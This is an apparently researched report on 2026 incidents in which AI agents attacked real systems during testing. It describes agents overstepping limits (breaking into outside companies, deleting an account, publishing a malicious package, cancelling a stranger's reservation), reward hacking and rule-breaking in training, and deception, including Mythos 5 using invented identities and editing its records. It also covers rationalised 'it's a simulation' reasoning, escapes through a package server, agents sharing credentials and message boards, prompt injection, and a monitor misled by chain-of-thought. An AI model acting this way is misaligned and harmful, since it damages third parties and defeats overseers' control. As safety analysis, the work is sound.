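Anthropic instructed another model to find training episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, reasoned its way around it and then violated it. It flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. For Mythos 5, 42% of the flagged episodes involved reasoning that the tests would not check for the violation. In one, the model decided that force-quitting a program technically broke the rules, but did it anyway because the grade depended only on the final file. Another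 13% involved a loophole.

In these episodes the model could see the rule, but the expected score outweighed it, which fits the reward hacking explanation. The overall rates are somewhat too high as a measure of broken limits, since 19% of the flagged episodes for Mythos 5 were invented excuses for giving up. Most of the episodes had minor consequences, and Anthropic is unsure how closely they relate to the attacks on real systems.

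### Four tests with a real internet connection

The four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, an agent has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. Each prompt stated that the agent had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic attaches to its products, as is usual in such tests. There were seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

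| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | What it did to real systems | How it described them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | Gained administrator access to an outside machine and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not get the flag, then found a real company with almost the same name | Downloaded user records and, in the most aggressive run, deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
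| Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise mentioned a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them | A simulation |
| Internal research model | The test shut down its target after 24 hours | Broke into one outside system | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company |

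Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 incident later than the others, among transcripts that its first search had missed, and has studied it less closely.

Unstated limits contributed to all four incidents. None of the prompts listed the systems that were in scope or restricted where the agent could search for the flag. They did contain the sentence about internet access, but it was a false claim about the environment. Anthropic now advises testers to write such limits as instructions, for instance "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if an agent finds a working connection, while the claim gives the agent a reason to think that whatever it has reached is not the internet.

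In three of the incidents, the agent could no longer reach its target or had failed to break into it, much like the agents with unsolvable tasks at OpenAI. The Opus 4.6 agent recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of another configuration error. The agent tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it attacked someone else's machine.

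A working way to quit might have made a large difference. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with instructions that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In all of these replays, the model quit within four turns of finding its target gone. When the replays began later, with the model already debating whether the internet it could see was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of them. The option is easy to provide, and these results suggest that agents are most likely to take it before they have found another way to continue.

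### Why Anthropic revised its July account

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) described the cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Anthropic wrote that because the prompt had ruled out internet access, the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. By September, it had withdrawn that judgement, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. In July, it had relied mainly on the chains of thought because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

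The September assessment attributes the incidents to the configuration error and two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

The researchers tested for bias by showing fresh copies of the model the text that each of Mythos 5's tool calls had returned, one piece at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly identified the evidence as real in about 1% of cases, described it as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in 27%. The gap was smaller for the research model, which labelled 31% of the evidence as real during the period when it was debating the matter, compared with 66%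 for fresh copies.

These comparisons are imperfect because the fresh copies had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet access. An agent that trusts its operator should require more evidence before it concludes that the internet is real, and how much more depends on the strength of each observation. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% probability that it is on the real internet, and each observation is twice as likely there as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, each observation doubles the odds, which begin at 1 to 99. The odds are 64 to 99 after six observations and 128 to 99 after seven, so after the seventh the agent should think it is more likely to be on the real internet than in a simulation.

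That calculation treats the observations as independent, but they are not if someone designed the simulation to look real. Test designers often include realistic details, as Anthropic noted in July, so a convincing login page is weak evidence that a system is real. But Mythos 5 encountered many unrelated services that all worked, and after it published its package, security companies' scanners began installing it. The model took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise. For the model to be right, someone would have had to build an enormous simulation for one test. The prompt seems a reasonable excuse for the model's first few mistakes, but it is hard to excuse the next thousand actions the same way.

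The change over time is better evidence of bias, because the sentence in the prompt stayed the same. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250, and almost to zero after the harness first condensed the transcript, at around action 870. It fell even though the model was gathering more evidence that the internet was real. After the harness condensed the transcript again, the figure jumped to about 40%, so the answers also depended on what the condensed version retained.

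The stated audience also affected Mythos 5's answers. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers under ordinary conditions and in 27% when the question included a promise that the operators would not see the reply. This difference should not have appeared if the model had simply been reporting a belief.

Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into written descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment a simulation at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The tool's descriptions can include made-up details, and the researchers call this evidence weak. They found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

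### Testing the simulation excuse

Mythos 5 does not seem to have attacked real systems only because it thought they were fake, since evidence that they were real did not make it more cautious. The researchers replayed the moment just before it committed to publishing the package and added details typical of a real system, such as genuine-looking certificates. The share of replays in which the model remarked that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

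A blunter message worked. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation, the model stopped trying to publish the package by its original route in every replay, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. Belief therefore did affect what Mythos 5 did, but it abandoned the original route only when it had no room left to doubt that the host was real.

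At one point Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5%. Going ahead was reckless even if it sincerely believed the target was probably not real, because a 5% chance of attacking strangers' computers is a high risk to take for a flag in a test. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less. When they asked this question in cases where it had admitted some possibility of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

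The excuse fits the research model better, because its mistaken belief that it was in a simulation does seem to have controlled its behaviour. It backed off in every replay where the researchers inserted a statement in its chain of thought that the situation was real, and in none where they inserted a statement that the internet was simulated. But the researchers also found that it was looking for a way to keep going. In replays that gave it unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it left those targets alone but always began searching for others that might be simulated.

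The excuse doesn't apply to either of the two Opus models. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its environment as a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. It assumed that it had permission because it could reach the company from the exercise and the names matched. It said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised, but when asked who had authorised it and whether that covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time that it had no authorisation.

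Replays confirmed that Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on what it was told about permission. It acted against the company in about 69% of unaltered replays, and in about 67% when a record was added showing that the business was years old. The rate fell to about 23% when a notice on the company's system said access was not permitted, and in nearly all of those cases the model read material without changing anything. A firm message from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Since the model responded well to information about permission, it could have asked for that information, but the question of ownership or authorisation came up in its chain of thought only 1.5% of the time in the replays.

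Evidence also conflicts on whether models generally behave worse when they think a situation is fake. In an earlier study, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. By contrast, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about how a test works, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Anthropic's simulated version of the capture-the-flag incidents is consistent with OpenAI's finding. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and in every one of those runs it had described either the whole environment or the people in it as fake.

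The conflict may come from differences in what the models thought the test was for, and OpenAI's experiments suggest something similar. A model that thinks it is being tested for good behaviour has a reason to behave well, but the obvious purpose of a capture-the-flag exercise is to measure hacking, so a model that concludes it is being tested there has a reason to hack. If this is right, "it thought it was a test" could explain either caution or aggression, and it excuses very little unless we also know what the model thought was being tested.

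Models also have some reason to suspect a simulation, because many of their training environments are simulations. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified something reckless, dishonest or destructive on the grounds that the website or application was fake. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was in a sandbox "anyway". It was in a sandbox, but the same reasoning leads to real theft when a model is wrong, and the incidents show that a model can be wrong for hours.

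The excuse also misled a second model, a monitor that Anthropic uses to check transcripts after a run for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions in the full Mythos 5 transcript, but about 50% when the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results.

### The run that stopped

Only the research model stopped because it recognised that it was attacking a real company. Late in its run, it came across the company's name and declared the system out of scope. In July, Anthropic saw this as a hopeful sign that more advanced models might respond more appropriately, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

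When the researchers replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, letting it continue for up to ten actions, it backed off only 5.5% of the time, which makes the original stop look more like luck. It never backed off when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, so the evidence that the company was real had some effect.

A low rate of stopping over ten actions could still add up over a long run. If every further stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945^10, or about 43%, and within 500 actions about 94%. But the decisions may not be independent. Whatever leads the model to continue once may lead it to continue every time, in which case it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. Even if the decisions are independent, the company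 under attack would have to wait a long time for the model to stop.

Training probably explains part of the difference between Mythos 5 and other models. Anthropic had built some training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. It released the version trained without them because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy. Anthropic now considers this choice a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

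This is closer to the controlled comparison that is missing for OpenAI's internal model, although it measures biased reasoning in simulations rather than attacks on real systems. It also does not show where the bias came from. Anthropic found milder forms of the bias throughout training. If the rewards had been teaching it, one would expect these forms to become more common as training went on, but they did not. Anthropic has not identified a root cause.

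## Why do sandboxes and permissions fail to hold an agent?

Anthropic's models misjudged their surroundings, but they could attack real companies only because a connection that should have been closed was open. Operators use sandboxes and permissions so that limits hold even when an agent's judgement fails. By 1988, computer scientists had already described most of the ways these controls fail.

### A barrier set up wrongly

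Models from four companies attacked real systems during exercises that Irregular ran. Anthropic disclosed its first cases on July 30, and OpenAI, Meta and Google followed over the next seven weeks. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one exercise, in which a model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized firm get into a production database. Irregular's engineers had invented a name for the firm, and their usual check missed a little-known real domain that matched it. The prompt gave the model the name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. The model kept to those addresses in nearly all runs. A model attacked a real system in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

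The name does not explain every case, since Mythos 5's error arose from a missing software package, but none of the cases could have happened without the open connection.

OpenAI (2026) reports that its models, like Anthropic's, had been told they had no internet access. One OpenAI model mistook a real website for its target, got in through a basic weakness and used credentials it found to operate the site. On August 5, Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's admission of the incident. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*, citing The Information, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and says it altered the other company's internal environment.

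Google's three cases happened in May, but Google confirmed them only on September 18. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes how Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one protected system and used credentials from a public repository to enter others. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had not thought the break-ins worth disclosing because they did no harm.

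The companies blame a misconfiguration, but a misunderstanding may have contributed. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures, which left it unclear how each side expected the exercises to run. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers have it. If one side expected a connection and the other did not, each side could have checked its own part of the set-up and found nothing wrong.

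Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder explained why this kind of mistake can last in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which lists principles for designing secure systems. Users complain when a setting wrongly blocks a request, but in normal use nobody notices when one wrongly allows access. Thousands of runs never used the open connection and were unaffected by it. Irregular notified the companies in late July, about two months after Gemini's break-ins.

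An operator can catch the mistake by having a program inside the sandbox try to reach an outside address before each run. The operator also needs to check the name again each time because, as Irregular points out, people keep registering new domains.

### A permitted service with its own connection

On July 9, an agent that had taken control of the machine beneath its OpenAI research sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory, the package server that OpenAI ran for its agents.

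OpenAI had installed the server partly as a safety measure, so that agents would not contact public package sites themselves. The server therefore had to accept requests from agents and fetch files from the internet. Flaws in its software let agents choose what it fetched, which gave them internet access through the server.

Butler Lampson described the general difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who gives private data to a program someone else wrote and wants to be sure the program cannot pass it on. The program might save the data to a file, send it to another program or hide it in the customer's bill. It might also signal the data to another program by varying how heavily it loads the computer. A program that cannot call other programs is easier to confine but seldom useful. Lampson therefore added a rule that if a confined program calls another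 program that is not trusted, the system must confine that program too.

OpenAI had confined its agents, but the server they called could still reach the internet. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) describes the same gap in ordinary lists of permitted addresses. People who write these lists consider what data could leave through each address, but forget that an agent that takes over a permitted service can also reach whatever that service can reach. GitLab recommends letting a package server contact only the package sites it serves. This restriction would have made Hugging Face much harder to reach, but it would still have exposed the package sites. Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents hacked one of those sites, RubyGems, in May.

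*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) gave the server's role its name. At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, a compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the billing records were lost. The compiler was a deputy acting on authority from two sources, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using for each file.

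Hardy's solution was to make the reference to a file carry the right to use it. The user could then have passed on only rights they already had. A package server built this way would have refused to fetch an arbitrary web page for an agent, because the agent had no right to visit that page.

At first, OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, but agents got out less than two days after the server came online. OpenAI has since removed the server from the agents' environment and now bars high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive" internet access, a restriction close to Lampson's rule.

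### One credential for many agents

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimise what users share, because any shared mechanism could let information pass between them. OpenAI's agents shared a credential and the server it gave access to, and this was enough for them to start the first message board.

Sharing a credential also multiplied the effect of a single flaw. In June, agents found a way to turn the ordinary credential into an administrator's, and every agent with the same credential could then do the same. When agents share a credential, an operator cannot cut off one misbehaving agent without cutting off the rest.

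OpenAI stopped giving new workloads the shared credential when it rebuilt the server. Within days, agents started a second message board, this time writing their messages in folder names. Separate credentials would have helped limit the damage, but the agents still shared a server.

That server also let agents use what earlier agents had discovered. On July 19, agents running a different model in a separate evaluation found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the server anyone could read. They used it to make themselves administrators. The next day, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

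### More access than the task needs

A personal agent usually works through its user's accounts, so it can do whatever those accounts can do. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* describes an Australian named Andrew who had OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, book his gym classes. The agent found a way to book classes months beyond the gym's normal limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). When Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class, he asked the agent if he could move up. It replied that the booking system had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". It had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew up to third. He asked the agent to put the person back, but it couldn't.

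The first fault was in the gym's software. According to ITWeb, it checked whether a customer could make a reservation or join a waitlist, but not whether the reservation they were cancelling was their own. Saltzer and Schroeder, like Anderson, held that a system must check every access. The gym's app presumably had no button for cancelling someone else's reservation, so most customers would never have discovered the missing check, but the agent could send requests directly to the booking system.

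Andrew's login also allowed more than the job required. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent should have been able only to read the timetable, book classes and join waitlists for one person. But the gym probably offered only one kind of login, so Andrew could not easily have granted less access. He could have required the agent to ask before it changed anything, though he would have lost some of the convenience he wanted from it.

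ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, treated the case as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves a goal in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. It advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review and approve the agents' actions, particularly when these may affect other people. The first recommendation would not have helped, because booking a gym class already looks low-risk. Approval would have helped only if the agent had needed it before testing whether it could cancel someone's place, because on a live system the test itself cancels the place.

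### Text that redirects the agent

Prompt injection, the planting of text that redirects an agent, works even when the agent has only the access it needs.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an attacker's instruction to forward recent invoices to an outside address. The harness adds the message to the prompt, so the model receives the user's request and the attacker's instruction in one stretch of text. If the model follows the instruction, the harness uses the user's credentials to send the invoices. The mail server accepts this because the user is allowed to send email, so the attacker gets the invoices without breaking into anything.

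The agent here is a confused deputy, like the compiler, but harder to fix. Under Hardy's solution, an instruction in an email would carry only the sender's authority, and the sender has no right to the invoices. But the model uses the whole prompt to choose an action, and the harness cannot reliably tell which sentence led to a tool call. An operator can still limit the damage by removing some of the agent's access while it reads untrusted text. For example, an agent that needs approval to send email cannot forward the invoices on its own, though it may still write a misleading summary.

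The agents on OpenAI's message board were vulnerable in a similar way, although no outside attacker was involved. OpenAI says messages between agents combined with impossible tasks and long, persistent runs to produce the incident. It now plans to train agents to withstand manipulation through unverified channels. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, notes that the agents on the board had their own scheme for signing messages. At best, a signature would have shown which agent sent an order, without giving that agent the authority to issue it.

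### The arithmetic of many attempts

Saltzer and Schroeder suggested comparing the effort needed to defeat a barrier with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities. That may be enough to stop a person typing guesses, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in under half a second. Likewise, a sandbox that would contain one agent may not contain a thousand.

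Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a gap. On average, 1.2 agents would find it, and the chance that at least one does is about 70% (1 − 0.999^1200).

If the agents share what they find, the chance that at least one of them finds this gap is still 70%, but all 1,200 can then use it. The average number that can get out rises from 1.2 to about 840.

Sharing matters even more when there are two barriers. Suppose each has a gap that an agent has a 0.1% chance of finding. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of finding both. If agents share what they find, the first to find the gap in the outer barrier tells the others, and all of them can then look for the gap in the inner one.

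| | Agents work alone | Agents share discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| One barrier: chance that anyone gets out | 70% | 70% |
| One barrier: average number able to get out | 1.2 | About 840 |
| Two barriers: chance that anyone gets out | 0.12% | 49% |

OpenAI sensibly recommends several independent controls, so that agents have to get past all of them. In the example, a second barrier gives far less protection when the agents can talk to one another. Preventing them from communicating is therefore a security measure too, and here it reduces the chance of an escape from 49% to 0.12%.

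The assumption of independence is unrealistic even without a message board. Most of the agents at OpenAI were copies of one model in similar sandboxes, so they would tend to notice and miss the same gaps. On July 9, two of them separately gained control of the machines beneath their sandboxes within a day. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model can find a certain gap, and that if it can, each copy has a 1% chance of finding it. The average chance per agent is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents finds the gap is only about 10%, and when one does, about a dozen typically do. The 70% figure could therefore be much too high for a single gap. It could also be too low for a whole sandbox, because a sandbox may have many gaps and OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents.

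Testing cannot easily show that a sandbox will hold. Suppose 1,000 agents try to escape from one and none succeeds. If each agent had a 0.3% chance of escaping, this would still happen about 5% of the time. At 0.3%, the chance that at least one of the next 1,200 agents escapes is about 97%.

The same arithmetic applies to Irregular's exercises, because Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before each release. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 runs attacked a real system.

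### Bad sandboxes or badly behaved agents?

Some security practitioners regard these events as ordinary engineering failures. One of them, writing in Tech Trenches, had a coding agent that twice sent code to a shared server, the second time despite a rule in capital letters forbidding it. He blames himself, because he had given the agent permission to send code and relied only on a written instruction to stop it. He sees the same mistake in the Irregular incidents, of which he counts nine: four at Anthropic, three at Google, and one each at OpenAI and Meta. He says they looked like a wave of escapes because the companies disclosed one supplier's failure on different days.

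The best evidence for this view is that a closed connection would have prevented all nine, whatever the models' goals. The models mostly got in through weak passwords, exposed credentials and similar basic faults. Irregular likewise argues that the main incident is weak evidence about any particular model, because most leading models could easily have exploited the real site.

Practitioners have a weaker case on Hugging Face, where agents used previously unknown flaws to escape a sandbox that OpenAI had tried to close. ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* suggests that a model known to be this capable should perhaps have had no network connection. OpenAI could also have taken many precautions without foreseeing those flaws, such as limiting what the package server could contact. On-call staff had also let an evaluation continue after an alert in June.

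The opposing view is that a well-aligned agent, one whose aims and judgement match what its operators intend, would not have used the open connection. Anthropic's September assessment supports this view, because in it Anthropic blames biased reasoning and recklessness in the models as well as the connection itself. The models also behaved differently once they were outside, which the set-up fault cannot explain because it was the same for each. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the company was real, whereas Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases.

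Google goes further and says that its incidents were not misalignment, because Gemini stopped once it realised what it was doing. This is hard to assess because Google has not named the model or the companies. The argument also depends on how quickly the model recognised the evidence. Mythos 5 almost never acknowledged that its targets were real, and a model like that could attack for hours without counting as misaligned by Google's standard.

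A test at the UK's AI Security Institute provides clearer evidence, because the institute had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. The prompt listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol still used a credential that another company's agent had left exposed, and opened accounts with outside providers. The task required neither. But an instruction was missing here too. The institute had not told the agents how they could use the connection, and it considers this a possible cause.

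The two views are compatible explanations of the Irregular incidents. An incident requires both an opening and an agent that uses it, so its probability is the chance of an opening multiplied by the chance that an agent exploits one. Reducing either chance to zero would prevent incidents. The very low rate of attacks also shows that the open connection was not enough by itself to cause one.

At OpenAI, the two factors are harder to separate. The agents found the openings because they kept searching after the permitted route had failed. An agent that stopped and reported that the task was impossible would probably never have discovered the server's flaws. As agents become more capable and persistent, their behaviour therefore affects how many openings there are as well as how often they use them. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its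 own today, but warns that this may change as models improve.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that running a model with the harness and instructions used in OpenAI's products could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold, without retraining. But an operator that ran 100 times as many agents could still expect about as many attacks as before.

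Where the operator controls the environment, fixing the barrier should come first, partly because a barrier is much easier to check than an agent's behavior. A program can test for an open connection in seconds. A tester would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, under conditions like those of real use, to show with 95% confidence that an agent misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs.

The gym case is different because Andrew did not control the booking system and could not have known that it lacked a check. Agents will use many other services with similar faults that their users cannot fix. Once Andrew had given the agent his login and let it act without asking him first, whether a stranger kept their place on the waitlist depended on the agent's behavior.

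## How often do agents act outside their boundaries?

Published rates range from 8% of test runs to about one transcript in 69 million. Agents' behaviour probably varies much less. Most of the spread comes from which tasks the researchers chose, what they counted as an incident and what total they divided by.

### Ten runs out of 122

The highest rate, 8.2%, comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in the test where GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another company's agent had left exposed. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that developers use to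 block help with hacking.

Mythos 5 took 17 of these out-of-bounds actions, spread across 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs combined, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6.6% of runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Outsiders can propose changes to such a project, and people called maintainers decide whether to accept them. The agent researched the maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve its code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files directly to people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run the code.

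The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a purpose-built isolated environment. On July 28, 2026, unusual network traffic set off a security alert at AISI, whose staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

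Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves open whether the agent knew it was deceiving real people. AISI declined an interview with Scientific American, so most of what outsiders know about the case comes from AISI's own account. AISI intends to have METR review the incident.

The 8.2% figure is a poor guide to what would happen in another test. The ten runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within the rules, although other agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

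The 122 runs are also unrepresentative, because they come from the one evaluation in which an alarm went off. AISI already restricted network access more tightly in its other evaluations, so the rate across all its testing would presumably be lower. AISI is now checking past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

### Six runs out of 141,006

In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about 1 in 23,500, it found that a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

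Both numbers were too low because the search had missed the transcripts that included the Opus 4.6 incident, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its work). A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

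Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 69 million, a rate roughly 2,900 times lower than July's. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a very large number of transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible, not because the models had become safer. A single run with subagents can also leave several transcripts, which inflates the total. Dividing by only the 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access gives 1 in 1.3 million, but this figure is no more correct than the other two.

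The wider scan is fairly good evidence that break-ins like these were rare in Anthropic's testing and training, assuming Claude recognises them when it reads them. It is much weaker evidence about lesser breaches, because Anthropic reported only whether it had found anything as severe. The seven runs don't include the false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example.

### Incidents that users post online

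AISI and Anthropic counted incidents in their own testing and training. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London looked for incidents in ordinary use. Their method relies on users posting screenshots when an AI system does something alarming.

The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from X, dated between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model discarded 94.6% of them as irrelevant, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, with mundane explanations less plausible. 895 posts scored 5 or more. After removing experiments and merging posts about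 the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents.

The paper calls these incidents "scheming-related". It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but its count also includes misaligned behaviour that wasn't covert, so an agent that openly ignored an instruction could qualify.

Of the 183,420 posts that had passed a filter for looking suspicious, 895, or 0.5%, held up on closer reading. Dividing the 698 incidents by the same number of posts gives about 0.4%, but that compares incidents with posts. Neither percentage is the share of AI conversations in which something goes wrong, because the filter had already selected suspicious-looking posts and people whose agents behave well have little reason to post a screenshot.

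Even that depends on the accuracy of Opus 4.6. On 52 test posts, its scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than two human reviewers agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to reveal a small error rate that would matter across so many posts. If the model wrongly passed 2 posts in every 1,000, those would make up about 367 of the 895, or 41%. However, the researchers told it to choose the lower score when in doubt, and it probably missed some real incidents too.

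The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, the number of suspicious posts grew by a factor of 1.7, so the number of incidents per suspicious post nearly tripled. More talk about misbehaving AI therefore does not seem to explain the increase. Greater use of agents might explain it. People gave agents more work over those months, but nobody outside the companies knows how much more. If use also grew by a factor of 4.9, each task was no more likely to go wrong in March than in October.

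The Centre now runs an ongoing count, the Loss of Control Observatory. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), it recorded over 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in 2026. The rise looks less dramatic next to the earlier study, which found 319 incidents in February and March, close to July's total. If the method stayed the same, the count must have dropped in between. In July, OpenAI also disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, which may have made users quicker to notice and post about incidents.

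The Observatory also found that the incidents were becoming more serious. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, mentions worsening deception and misalignment. Eastern Eye describes AI systems that posed as their own human operators, or imitated a user's writing style to give themselves permission to act. The collection also includes the cancelled gym reservation. These cases show that such breaches happen outside tests, but they are less useful for judging whether the typical breach has become worse, since people are more likely to post striking cases on X than dull ones.

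METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has the same limitation, because it collects cases without a count of the runs they came from. Of its 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Incidents that involve both are more likely to be included in such a list, so the 25 probably overstates how often the two occur together.

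### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| Counted as an incident | Number | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 10 runs | 122 hacking tests with open internet access | 8.2% |
| Break-in at a real organisation | 6 runs | 141,006 test runs that might have had internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| Break-in, or something as severe | 7 runs | About 481 million transcripts from testing and training | 1 in 69 million |
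| Clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour | 698 incidents | 183,420 suspicious posts on X | 0.4% |

The rate in AISI's runs was about 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's July search, but nobody can tell from the table how much of that gap reflects the agents' behaviour. AISI knew that all of its runs had internet access, whereas Anthropic selected runs that might have had it. If only 73 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs had a working connection and a reason to use it, the rate among those 73 would also be 8.2%. The real number was probably higher than 73, but it isn't known.

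The definitions also differ. AISI counted actions whether or not they succeeded, while Anthropic counted only runs in which a model gained unauthorised access. The attempt on the open-source project failed, so it would not have met Anthropic's definition, and perhaps few of AISI's ten runs would have. Anthropic would presumably have counted more than six runs under AISI's definition.

The safeguards and tasks also differ. The agents at AISI and in Anthropic's evaluations ran without the filters that come with public products, while the users posting on X mostly had whatever protection their product provided. Those users asked for ordinary things, such as help with code, and had not told a model to break into a network.

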